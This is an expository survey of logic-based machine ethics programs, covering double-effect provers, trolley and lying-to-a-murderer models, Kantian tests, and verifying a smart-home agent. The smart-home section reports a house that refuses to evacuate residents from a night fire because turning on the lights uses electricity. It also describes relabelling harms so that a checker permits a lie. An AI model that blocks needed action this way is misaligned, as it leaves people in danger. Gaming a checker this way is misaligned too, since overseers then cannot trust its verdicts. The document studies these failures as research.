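Write Γ for everything the program takes as given, including physics, the situation and facts about the agent's mind. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ has a proof from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it has none. Each effect has a utility, which is positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. An act α complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions up to a chosen time horizon (simplified here):

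| Clause | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | the agent has no duty to refrain | ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬α) |
| F2 | the net good exceeds a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ (utility of what α starts − utility of what α ends) > γ |
| F3a | the agent intends some good effect | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, g) for at least one good effect g |
| F3b | the agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, b) for every bad effect b |
| F4 | no bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬(b ▷ g) for every bad b and good g |

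F3a requires the net good to exceed γ even when we ignore every good effect that the agent doesn't intend. Someone who moves the switch to hear it click, and saves five people by accident, therefore fails F3a. HERA would accept this motive if hearing the click counted as a benefit.

The threshold in F2 is a fixed amount, not a ratio, so a low threshold is about as lenient as HERA's proportion condition.

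The authors also describe, but leave for future work, the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. To check it, a program would have to reason about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

The symbol ▷ in F4 means "is a means to". To test whether b is a means to g, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in b and checks whether g still comes about. If it doesn't, b is a means to g. HERA's but-for test removes only the harmful event, so someone could argue that the death of the man on the footbridge was a side effect because he might have survived the collision. This test removes the man himself, and since nothing else stops the trolley, his death counts as a means.

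This neatly answers the problem of closeness, but the test goes wrong when the harm and the benefit involve the same thing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that it becomes unintuitive when somebody hits a window with a bat, because deleting the objects involved in the blow deletes the window too. A more worrying case is an injection that hurts a child's arm but protects the child from measles. If we delete the child, nobody gets protected, so the pain counts as a means and the doctrine forbids the injection.

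### Two trolley cases with proofs

In the paper's simulations, the trolley threatens two people instead of five. The agent can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill a third person, or push that person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1 and γ is 0.5. If we count a prevented death as something the act ends, both acts have a net good of −1 − (−2) = 1 and so pass F2.

To satisfy F3a, the designers put an obligation to keep the two people alive into Γ. A rule of the calculus then makes the agent intend whatever it correctly believes it ought to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive the obligation from something more basic, but they point out that experimenters also tell their participants to save the people. Both acts also pass F3b, because nothing in Γ leads to an intention to kill, and F1, because nothing in Γ forbids either act.

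Only F4 separates the cases. If we delete the third person, the trolley in the switch case still changes tracks and the two people live, but in the footbridge case it kills them. So switching the trolley complies and pushing the man does not. In the ONERA model, the push also failed because the designer had labelled it bad, but here the objection to using the man counts only once.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
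|---|---|---|
| Formulae in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s (holds) | 0.055 s (fails) |

Checking the other three non-numerical clauses took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The whole process therefore took about four seconds, which would be fast enough for a system that gives advice but too slow for a car about to crash.

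A theorem prover called ShadowProver does the checking. It first replaces each statement about beliefs, intentions or duties with a plain symbol and passes the result to an ordinary first-order prover. If that fails, it uses the rules for these statements to derive more formulae, then tries again. When it succeeds, the operator gets a proof as well as a verdict, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or a rule.

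The doctrine applies only to acts here, so refraining from the push gets no verdict. But Γ still contains the obligation to save the two people, and an agent that stands still on the bridge violates that obligation.

### Building the doctrine in, or checking from outside

A designer can build an agent that reasons with the clauses from the start, or add the clauses as a layer on top of an existing system, much as software engineers use one program to check another for bugs.

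A checker needs to know the system's intentions as well as its behaviour. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. The cars have the same utilities and options, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine of double effect. The checker cannot work out intentions from utilities, because an agent may value an outcome without intending it. Most people would love to win a million dollars but don't intend to, since they know they probably won't.

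The system must therefore expose at least its intentions and the prohibitions that apply to it. This is easy for a classical planning program, which receives an explicit goal. It is harder for a system that only maximises a reward, because its designers have to give it goals and split its states into good and bad effects. The authors say the layer could also sit on top of a deep neural network that exposes this information, but getting the network to expose it is hard. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) still describes combining ethical theories with adaptive learning in a single architecture as an open challenge.

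Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose using an AI that guards guns to check people in this way. In one simulation, the AI locks the gun of a man who is about to commit a mass shooting. In the other, it lets somebody shoot him to save four law enforcement officers. The proofs took less than one second and three seconds on a laptop. A real system would have to determine what the person holding the gun intends, which is much harder than looking up a planner's goal.

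The 2017 test for means allows the second shooting for an odd reason. If we delete the gunman, the officers are safe, so under the test his death is not a means of saving them, even though the shot saves them by stopping him.

### Giving up one's own life

The means clause rules out a soldier throwing herself on a grenade to protect others, because her body is what shields them. The deletion test makes the problem worse, because deleting the agent also deletes everything it does, so any harm to the agent counts as a means to whatever it achieves. For example, a firefighter who burns her hand while carrying a child out of a house fails F4, because nobody would rescue the child without her, even though the burn is a side effect.

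Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, give an extended version of the doctrine that allows self-sacrifice. It leaves the clauses about intention alone and changes the other three:

- The agent believes that the act is not forbidden.
- The agent believes that the net good exceeds γ.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one, unless the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on itself.

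Because of the first two changes, a mistaken agent can still comply with the doctrine. A robot that enters a burning house to save two people complies even if they have already left. This seems fair to the robot, but no clause requires good evidence for its beliefs, so a robot that relies on a broken sensor also complies.

The exception for self-sacrifice is stricter because it requires knowledge, and in this logic an agent can know only what is true. A robot that wrongly believes an explosion will hurt only itself does not qualify, which is sensible because the explosion would hurt someone else.

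The word "itself" also needs care. Suppose a robot knows that the explosion will destroy only unit 7, but doesn't know that it is unit 7. It then doesn't know that the harm falls only on itself, just as the detective knew about the knife's owner but not about Moe. Philosophers call a belief about oneself as oneself a *de se* belief. The extended doctrine needs a way to express such beliefs, but the 2019 paper describes a prover for a simplified logic that lacks one. The RAIR Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which produced this work, has also studied self-awareness in robots, and reports that one called Cogito passed the mirror test, which checks whether something recognises its own reflection.

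In another example, a robot can roll onto a grenade to save two people nearby. Its situation is the same as the drone's, but without the factory. Suppose each person's death has a utility of −10, the robot's destruction has a utility of −1, and γ is 5.

| Clause | 2017 version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Not forbidden | passes | passes if the robot believes this |
| Net good above γ | passes (20 − 1 = 19) | passes if the robot believes this |
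| Intends a good effect | passes | passes |
| Intends no bad effect | passes | passes |
| Harm is not a means | fails | passes if the robot knows the harm falls only on itself |

The extended doctrine therefore permits the sacrifice. It would still forbid the robot from pushing a second, empty robot onto the grenade, because that harm would not fall on the agent. The fix for the drone case, which limits the means clause to harms to people, would allow that push but not the soldier's sacrifice, so a designer could adopt both changes.

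Whether the harm falls only on the robot is also debatable. If a robot has no welfare of its own, its destruction is a loss to its owner, and the exception doesn't apply. The exception seems to suit soldiers better than machines, but a soldier's death can also harm their family, and on a strict reading the exception doesn't apply if anyone else suffers. In practice, the designer decides whether it applies by choosing which effects to list.

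A deeper difficulty is that the clause against intending bad effects has no exception. Many philosophers think that anyone who uses a harm as a means also intends it. If they are right, the robot intends its own destruction, so the exception to the means clause doesn't make the sacrifice permissible. Aquinas's followers could reply that the robot intends only to cover the grenade. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person whose only defence against a potentially lethal attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. On the view it attributes to Aquinas's followers, this person can intend only to incapacitate the attacker while foreseeing his death. The reply is less convincing for a robot that must blow itself up to open a floodgate, because that robot sets out to produce the explosion.

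The clause is still useful for people, because it distinguishes a soldier who wants to save her friends from one who wants to die and sees the grenade as an opportunity.

### When the prover finds no proof

Sometimes Γ contains too little information to prove a claim or its negation. For example, if a designer forgets to assign a utility to the robot's destruction, the prover may not be able to show whether the net good exceeds γ. The 2017 definition has no third verdict for this. An act complies if and only if it meets all the clauses, so an act with missing information is judged non-compliant, the same as an act that provably breaks a rule.

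Missing information doesn't always count against the act, though. F2, F3a and F4 require proofs, but F3b requires only that there is no proof of a bad intention. A car that exposes its intention to save the person and hides its intention to kill the dog passes both clauses about intention. A checker therefore needs information about what the system does not intend as well as what it intends.

For F1, the effect of missing information is unclear. The authors explain the clause as "not forbidden", but their formula, Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬α), literally requires that there be no proof that the act is permitted, presumably by mistake. They could have meant that the program must prove the act is not forbidden, or only that it must fail to prove the act is forbidden. The difference matters for a robot in an unfamiliar situation, because if Γ contains no rule about the act, the first reading rejects it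 and the second accepts it.

In their simulation of the mass shooting, Bringsjord and colleagues have the AI keep the gun locked once it has proved that firing is forbidden, unless it can also prove that double effect overrides the ban. This caution is a good default for a would-be murderer's gun, but it would also stop a police officer from firing if the second proof took too long.

Searching for a proof can take too long because first-order logic is undecidable, so no program can always tell whether a formula has a proof. A complete prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever. The algorithm in the 2019 paper is supposed to return a proof if one exists and "fail" otherwise, which no program can do for every input. Govindarajulu and colleagues had also not yet proved that it finds only valid proofs and misses none. A robot has to stop searching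 at some point, which is risky for F3b because a longer search might have revealed an intention to cause harm.

A designer could turn these failures into an undetermined verdict. The program would return ⊤ if it proved that the act meets every clause, ⊥ if it proved that the act violates at least one, and "?" otherwise. F3b would have to require a proof that the agent does not intend the harm, which might produce many "?" verdicts. This use of "?" fits the ONERA definition well, since it is unclear whether the act violates a principle. The program should also report whether it lacked a premise or ran out of time, because an operator can supply a premise or allow more time, though neither would help Sen's Ashraf, who lacks a ranking.

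The prover may also find both a proof that an act is permitted and a proof that it is forbidden. If two sensors contradict each other and the program accepts both reports, standard logic lets it prove anything. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an artificial agent that must solve an ethical problem using what several other agents have told it. It has to decide which of their claims to accept before it can judge any act.

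## A lie told to a killer: rules with exceptions

The care robot lied to help the man it was talking to. A harder question is whether somebody may lie to a person who would use the truth to kill. In 1796 the political writer Benjamin Constant argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that a murderer looking for his victim has lost that right. Immanuel Kant replied in 1797 that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions, even towards a murderer. He added that liars are responsible for the harm their lies do, because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether their words are true.

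Icard et al. turned this dispute into a logic program, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939) as the test case. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists try to make a captured anarchist, Pablo Ibbieta, reveal where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon has gone to his family's house. In the program's stylised version of the plot, he lies twice. He first says Ramon is in Madrid, which is false. When the Falangists press him, he says Ramon is at the cemetery. He believes this is false too, but Ramon is hiding there, and the Falangists kill him.

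Kant may not have held the view that Constant attacked. *Rightful Machines* argues that Kant was defending a legal duty of truthfulness in official declarations, such as testimony in court, and never answered Constant's ethical question. The programs below use the traditional reading, in which lying is always wrong.

### Rules that hold by default

Icard et al. use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which rules can have exceptions. Their rule for Constant's position, slightly simplified, is:

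forbidden(lie) ← breaks_principle(lie), not excused(lie)

The arrow means "if", and "not" stands for default negation, so "not excused(lie)" holds whenever the program cannot derive "excused(lie)". The program therefore forbids the lie unless it can derive an excuse. If we add the fact that the listener is a murderer and a rule that this excuses lying, the program no longer forbids the lie.

In ordinary logic, new premises never remove a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning they can. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) gives the example of a bird that we expect to fly until we learn that it is a penguin.

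Default negation is hard to use when the search for a proof can go on forever, as it can in first-order logic. Icard et al. avoid this problem by including only finitely many people, places and statements, so the program can always determine whether it can derive something.

The program outputs one or more answer sets. Each is a collection of statements that satisfies all the rules and contains nothing the rules don't support. In the program for *The Wall*, each answer set describes one thing Pablo could do and its consequences.

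Several answer sets can also show that a question is still open. Ganascia (2007) wrote an earlier program for the murderer's question in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*. When the program contained only the information that lying and murder are bad, the speaker lied in half of the answer sets and told the truth in the other half. In the ONERA model, both options would be undetermined. To get a definite answer, Ganascia had to add that a lie is better than a murder.

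### What Pablo believes and what is true

Icard et al. give the program two lists of facts, one for Pablo's beliefs and one for the world:

| | Pablo's beliefs | The world |
|---|---|---|
| Where Ramon is | family's house | cemetery |
| Places the Falangists would find believable | family's house, cemetery, Madrid | family's house, cemetery |
| Whether the Falangists are murderers | yes | yes |

The same rules of cause and effect apply to both lists. These are the main ones:

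- If Pablo names a believable place, the Falangists check it.
- If they check the place where Ramon is, they kill him.
- If they check a place where Ramon isn't, they harm Pablo for lying, unless he has escaped.
- If they go to check Madrid, Pablo can escape.

Applied to Pablo's beliefs, these rules give the consequences he expects. Applied to the facts of the world, they give the actual consequences.

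The program also uses the two lists to classify what Pablo says:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| The speaker doesn't believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

"Madrid" is an objective lie and "cemetery" is an erroneous lie. The program does not represent an intention to deceive, so it would also classify an actor's lines on stage as lies.

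### The theories as rules

The deontological framework has two absolute maxims: don't be dishonest, and don't enable a killing. Both lies break the first. Naming the family's house is honest, but it breaks the second, because Pablo expects the Falangists to find Ramon there and kill him. The framework therefore forbids Pablo from naming any place. It permits silence, which breaks neither maxim, although he can expect the Falangists to hurt him for it.

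Constant's position has the same two duties, but the duty of honesty now has an exception. Icard et al. encode two versions:

- Killer exception: Pablo may lie if the listener is a murderer, who does not deserve the truth.
- Outcome exception: Pablo may lie if he expects the truth to have worse consequences.

Ganascia's 2007 program had combined these ideas by defining a listener as undeserving if telling them the truth would do more harm than lying. In *The Wall*, each exception excuses both lies.

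The consequentialist framework adds up utilities, with −4 for each killing and −3 for each harm. A lie costs nothing in itself, because Icard et al. consider its badness negligible when lives are at stake. The framework permits only the decisions with the highest total. If we assume that the Falangists harm Pablo once for silence or for an unbelievable answer, the totals are:

| Pablo's answer | Expected total | Actual total |
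|---|---|---|
| Madrid, then escape if they go there | 0 | −3 |
| Cemetery | −3 | −4 |
| Family's house | −4 | −3 |
| Silence | −3 | −3 |

The program's verdicts on the two lies are:

| Framework | Madrid | Cemetery |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | forbidden | forbidden |
| Constant, killer exception | permitted | permitted |
| Constant, outcome exception | permitted | permitted |
| Consequentialist, expected outcomes | permitted, with escape | forbidden |
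| Consequentialist, actual outcomes | permitted | forbidden |

Icard et al. also judge each statement on its own, without considering silence or escape. Both lies are then permissible when judged by their expected outcomes. The program rejects the cemetery lie only when it compares complete decisions, because Pablo expects that saying "Madrid", followed by an escape, would harm nobody.

If answers are scored by their actual outcomes, naming the family's house scores −3, the same as Madrid, so the framework permits it too. Pablo would believe he was giving his friend away, and the framework would permit it because he happened to be wrong. Scoring by actual outcomes may be tolerable for judging his answer afterwards, but Pablo could not use it to decide what to say.

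The outcome exception uses the same utilities but is less demanding than consequentialism. It excuses any lie that Pablo expects to turn out better than the truth, even if another lie would be better still. The cemetery lie is excused because its utility is −3 and the truth's is −4. Since any improvement is enough, the exception would also excuse lies with much less at stake.

The utilities are hard to defend because two harms add up to −6, which counts as worse than a killing. If Pablo expected the Falangists to harm him twice for any other answer, he would have to give Ramon away under the expected-outcome framework.

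The verdicts also depend on how the programmers read each theory. *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, a March 2025 talk by Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, presented an earlier encoding of the same five frameworks. In that encoding, the outcome exception excused only the Madrid lie, and judging by actual outcomes ruled out both lies because the program added their consequences together. An operator told that "Constant's theory" permits a lie would need to know which encoding produced the verdict.

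### Changing the facts but not the rules

Icard et al. wrote two variants of the story to show that a designer can model a new situation by changing the facts but not the rules.

In one variant, a good friend asks Pablo where Ramon is. The friend is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. Pablo lies and says that Ramon is at the cemetery. To model this, the designer only has to delete the fact that the questioner is a murderer. The killer exception then no longer applies, so the version of Constant's position that uses it forbids the lie. The outcome exception still permits the lie, because Pablo still expects the truth to get Ramon killed. The deontological framework still forbids it.

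Constant might well have objected to the verdict under the killer exception. A friend who is about to kill Ramon seems to have lost the right to the truth as much as any other murderer. The program doesn't account for this because its exception depends on how the person is labelled, not on what the person is about to do. A designer could add another exception for friends with a motive, then another for the next unforeseen case. Bonnemains and colleagues raised this difficulty with Ganascia's program in 2018, noting that somebody has to model every exception.

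In the other variant, the Falangists really would believe that Ramon is in Madrid, so they look there and Pablo escapes. The designer represents this by adding one fact to the list for the world. Icard et al. use this variant to show that Constant's position and expected-outcome consequentialism give different verdicts. Constant's position permits both lies, while expected outcomes favour only the one about Madrid. But the added fact cannot explain this difference, because expected outcomes depend on Pablo's beliefs, and he already believed that the Falangists would find Madrid credible.

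The new fact does change the actual outcomes. The total for Madrid followed by an escape rises from −3 to 0, so Madrid becomes the only decision that the actual-outcome framework permits. Silence and the family's house, which had tied with Madrid, are now forbidden.

### No way to say "I don't know"

The program has only two verdicts, and it permits any act it cannot show to be forbidden. Missing information therefore counts in favour of an act, whereas in the 2017 program for double effect it usually counted against the act. For example, if a designer forgot to write the rule that the Falangists kill Ramon when they find him, the deontological framework would permit Pablo to tell them where he thinks Ramon is.

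Beliefs also have only two values. If a statement is missing from Pablo's list of beliefs, the program treats it as something he believes to be false. Icard et al. acknowledge that they therefore cannot represent what some philosophers call bullshit, where a speaker neither believes nor disbelieves what he says.

Suppose Pablo has no idea where Ramon is, so we delete his belief about the family's house. The program then classifies any place he names as a lie, even if he is making an honest guess. It also predicts that he expects no danger to Ramon from naming the cemetery, because his list of beliefs doesn't place Ramon there. A real person in his position would worry about naming the right place by accident, which is what happens in the story.

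The outcome exception also fails, because it compares the lie with the answer Pablo believes to be true, and he no longer has one. With no exception to apply, the program forbids him from naming a random place to mislead the Falangists.

Answer set programming can fix part of this. Besides default negation, it has classical negation, written ¬, which holds only if the program can derive that something is false. A designer could record "Ramon is not in Madrid" as a separate belief and count a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. When Pablo has no belief either way, the program could return "undetermined". It still could not calculate how likely he is to name the right place, because that would require probabilities.

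### From trolleys to lies

The program for *The Wall* builds on earlier work on the trolley problem by some of the same researchers. In 2015 Berreby and colleagues objected to a program in which the programmer stated, case by case, whether a killing was intentional, because such a program only repeats the programmer's judgement. They wanted to describe the world without ethics, then add general ethical rules that the program could apply to that description.

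Their description uses the event calculus, the axioms about change at the core of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic. The track consists of numbered sections. If the agent moves the switch at time 0, the train rolls along the side track and at time 4 hits the person on it. The program traces causes along this chain. An event causes a fact if it brings that fact about, and a fact causes an event if the event could not have happened without it.

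This definition does not depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, but Berreby and colleagues' program correctly identifies it as the cause. It would presumably also find that the crew of the sinking boat caused the death of the man they threw overboard.

Agents can also be responsible for what they prevent. In this model, one event prevents a second if it removes something the second needed, everything else the second needed was in place, and the second doesn't happen. Moving the switch therefore prevents the crash into the five.

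The program uses both ideas to apply the doctrine of double effect. Among other things, it forbids an action that causes one bad event which then prevents another. Pushing the man causes a fatal crash that stops the train before it reaches the five, so the program forbids the push. Moving the switch also leads to one person's death, but that death prevents nothing, so the program permits the move. Nobody has to label either killing as intentional, but the designer does have to supply a list of rights, such as the right to life, because the program counts an event as bad if it violates one.

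To judge proportionality, the program compares the number of people in each bad event with the number in each good one. Bonnemains and colleagues criticised this in 2016 because it reduces proportionality to counting lives. The criticism is fair, since the rule could not compare the civilians in the drone dilemma with the factory.

The rule also gives wrong results when only lives are at stake, because it compares events in pairs and never adds them up. It permits an act that kills two people as a side effect of saving five. If the same act also saved a sixth person from a separate accident, the rule would forbid it, because the two deaths outnumber that one rescue.

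In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) replaced the head count with a weighted one. The program multiplies the number of people by a weight for who they are and a weight for the value or right at stake, then subtracts the bad from the good. They also separated the theory of what is good from the theory of what is right, so a designer can change one and keep the other.

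They tested this with a doctor who can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. With all weights set to 1, the totals are:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total if only cures are good | Total if not being killed is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A utilitarian who values cures must choose Gamma, but one who values respect for the right to life must choose Alpha. The doctrine of double effect forbids Gamma whichever of these is valued, because 30 of the cured patients survive only with organs from the 30 who died.

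### Can a program work out that lying is wrong?

In the program for *The Wall*, the maxim against lying is a single line of code that treats any dishonest statement as a violation. The deontological verdict on Pablo's lies therefore repeats the rule the programmers wrote. Kant thought that reason could do more than apply a given rule, by asking whether everybody could act on the same principle.

Ganascia tried to program this idea in 2007. If an agent adopts lying as a principle, the program assumes everybody else adopts it too. It then derives that nobody can trust anybody, and rejects the principle. *Rightful Machines* objects that this turns Kant into a consequentialist, because the program rejects lying for its bad result. It adds that the verdicts merely reflect the programmer's choices.

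Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, offer a test that comes closer to Kant. They describe an agent's plan as a set of reasons C for an action A. The plan passes if:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

The symbol ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe what follows, P means that what follows is physically possible, and ⇒ₓ means that agent x takes the reasons to justify the action. So the agent must be able to rationally believe that everybody with these reasons could act this way while the reasons still held for the agent.

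Suppose I steal a watch from a shop because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would install security and I could no longer get away with it. The plan fails because it would defeat one of my own reasons, whether or not a world full of thieves would be bad.

Lying for money fails in the same way. Suppose I promise to repay a loan, knowing that I won't, because I need cash and the lender will believe me. If everybody in need of cash did this, lenders would stop believing such promises. The program can derive that the lie is wrong without an explicit rule against lying.

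Pablo's reasons are that a killer wants to know where somebody is and that a false answer will send the killer elsewhere. If everybody lied to killers, killers might stop believing what people told them, and the lie would fail the test. But they might still go and look, since checking a cemetery takes little effort, and then the lie would pass. Kim and colleagues accept that the truth of such a claim is a question of fact. For the theft, they suggest asking shop owners how they would react, but killers would be harder to survey.

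If the lie fails the universalisation test, Kim and colleagues could end up with the strange result that Pablo is permitted to knock out his interrogators but not to lie to them. They allow people to use force to stop somebody from unethically harming others, but they also require every plan to pass the test.

The verdict also depends on how the agent describes its reasons. If Pablo includes Ramon Gris and this particular cemetery in his reasons, hardly anybody else will share them, and the lie easily passes the test. Kim and colleagues therefore require the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. For the theft, the reasons must refer to an item in a shop, not a watch. This rules out convenient details, but somebody still has to work out what the agent's most general reasons are.

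Even with the right description, the test can reject harmless plans. Suppose I swim at seven in the morning because the pool is quiet then. If everybody who likes a quiet pool came at seven, it would be crowded, and my reason would no longer hold. The plan fails the test in the same way as the theft, although an early swim isn't wrong. To permit it, a designer would have to add an exception by hand.

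## The smart home and the library: misfiring rules and uncertain outcomes

A swimmer can ignore a test that rejects a harmless swim, but the residents of a smart home may have no such choice if a program decides whether to get them out of a fire. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, describe such a program in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. It ran on Juno, their group's re-implementation of HERA, and applied the principle of double effect. The developers wanted it to turn on the lights and evacuate the house if a fire broke out after dark, but it classified this as impermissible.

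### Why the house would not evacuate

In a simplified version of the model, the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The equations work as in HERA (∧ means "and"):

lights on := turn on lights

can see := lights on ∨ daylight

leave house := attempt evacuation ∧ can see

danger := fire

safe := leave house ∨ ¬danger

The equation for danger comes from a fuller version of the model in Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, being safe has a utility of 10, and everything else has a utility of 0. The designers also recorded the intended effect of each action. Turning on the lights is meant to result in the lights being on, and attempting an evacuation is meant to result in people leaving.

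At night, the right choice is to do both. The program checks five conditions:

| Condition | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act | neither action is bad in itself | passes |
| No bad aim | one aim, "lights on", has a utility of −1 | fails |
| Good aim | the other aim, "leave house", has a utility of 0 | fails |
| Means | "lights on" (−1) is a but-for cause of "safe" (10) | fails |
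| Proportion | −1 + 10 = 9 | passes |

Dennis and Fisher blame the means condition. If we force "lights on" to be false, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. Using electricity is therefore a harm that serves as a means to a good end.

The two failures about aims are easier to fix. A designer could record that the lights are meant to let people see and the evacuation is meant to make them safe. The plan would then pass both conditions about aims but still fail the means condition.

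The other options are no better. Turning on the lights alone rescues nobody, and if the house tries to evacuate people in the dark, they can't see to leave. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* that Juno does nothing when no action is permissible, so the aim of saving electricity would keep the residents in a burning house.

### Moving the harm

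The group could not agree on a solution when it first presented Juno in 2021. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making the use of electricity a separate, later effect:

resources used := lights on

The −1 moves from "lights on" to "resources used". If we force "resources used" to be false, people can still see and leave, so the harm is no longer a means. With the aims corrected as well, the evacuation passes all five conditions.

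This repair is risky because the same trick would allow the care robot to lie to Mr Smith. A designer could give his false belief a utility of 0 and add "trust damaged := false belief" with a utility of −1. His health doesn't depend on the damaged trust, so the program would permit the lie. A designer can move almost any harm off the causal path this way, and the program cannot distinguish an honest correction from an excuse. Limiting the means condition to harms to people, as suggested for the drone, seems safer, because it would permit the evacuation and still forbid the lie.

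In Dennis's fuller version, leaving the house also has a utility of −1. Because people become safe by leaving, the means condition would block an evacuation even in daylight. Dennis and colleagues avoid this in their 2021 case study by setting the utility of leaving to 0 when there is a fire.

The programmers had encoded the principle correctly, and each line of the model looks reasonable. Lights use electricity, people need light to see, and they need to see to get out. The problem arises when these lines are combined, because the only way to safety involves the trivial cost of electricity and the principle treats all costs as harms.

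This undermines a common argument for writing ethics down, that the people affected can read and approve the values. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved this model without noticing the problem.

### Searching for failures in advance

Model checking is one way to find such failures. It explores everything a program could do, given every combination of information it might receive, and tests whether a stated property always holds. The simplified house has four cases, since there may or may not be a fire and it may be light or dark. With the aims corrected, the house fails to evacuate only when there is a fire in the dark, so testing it only by day would miss the problem. A model checker would try all four cases and return the failure as a counter-example.

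For the smart home, Dennis and colleagues wrote the property as:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B means the agent believes something, and D means it has attempted an action. So whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. They proved this automatically for a utilitarian and a Kantian version of the agent, covering every sequence of changes between situations such as day, night and fire.

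The proof guarantees less than a resident might assume. A house that sounded the alarm in the dark without turning on the lights would satisfy the property, because it would have attempted an evacuation. A house that waited an hour before attempting one would also satisfy it, since "eventually" sets no deadline.

The property also doesn't stop the house from evacuating its occupants when there is no fire. The Kantian agent could do this because its principle only rules actions out, and it permits a needless evacuation just as it permits turning on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions that the Kantian one permitted.

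Model checking can also expose hidden assumptions. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that protects a person from hazards and ranks its possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The model checker confirmed that the robot breaks the law about protecting itself only when every alternative breaks a more important law. But Dennis writes in *Evaluating Machine Ethics* that the robot is guaranteed to settle on a task only if the rankings are transitive. Otherwise it could rank task 1 above task 2, task 2 above task 3, and task 3 above task 1.

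A model checker cannot find a mistake that the model shares with the property being checked, or a danger that both leave out. If the front door jams in the heat and no equation includes the door, the proof still succeeds. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, make the general point that a correct reasoner with wrong predictions can still get the wrong result. Somebody also has to think of the properties to check, and Dennis notes that machine ethics has no standard set of them.

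Another approach is to compare the machine's choices with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes this as an ethical Turing test, which a machine passes if enough of its answers match. The test would detect the smart home's error, since no ethicist would leave people in a fire to save electricity. It would help less with the footbridge case, because ethicists disagree about it.

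### Judging a choice from how it might turn out

The outcome of each of the smart home's actions was known. In a well-known puzzle, by contrast, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. Water is rising, and we can block one shaft. If we block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live. If we block the other, all ten die. If we block neither, nine live.

The ONERA model does not account for such uncertainty. Under the model, blocking neither shaft would be unacceptable, because blocking the miners' shaft is better wherever they are. But if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking neither seems clearly right. It saves nine people for certain, while blocking a shaft at random saves five on average. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) applies a new logic to this puzzle. In that logic, an agent ought to take the action with the highest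 expected value, which depends on how desirable and how likely its outcomes are.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that expected value requires measuring everything on a single scale. Duties raise a different problem, because almost every action is forbidden if any chance of breaking a duty makes it wrong. Allowing small chances requires someone to choose a threshold.

Hansson proposes hypothetical retrospection instead. The agent imagines each way its choice could turn out, then asks whether, looking back, the choice was defensible given what it knew at the time. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the idea into a program. Their example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still say that an even chance of a holiday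 was worth more than an apple, while someone who takes the apple has to admit to having passed up that chance. The coin toss is therefore the better choice, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require calculating how much more a holiday is worth than an apple.

In the program, an ethical decision problem is a tuple ⟨A, B, S, U, F, I, m⟩:

- A is the set of available actions.
- B is the set of branches, which are the possible courses of events after an action.
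- S is a set of true-or-false variables that describe the world, and I gives their initial values.
- U lists utilities in classes, where anything in a higher class matters immeasurably more than anything in a lower one.
- F lists forbidden states, such as somebody having broken a law.
- m assigns to each action its possible branches.

The program compares branches of different actions. Suppose action a₁ could lead to branch b₁, and action a₂ to branch b₂. For each moral principle, b₁ counts against b₂ if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

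- Did b₂ violate the principle when b₁ did not?
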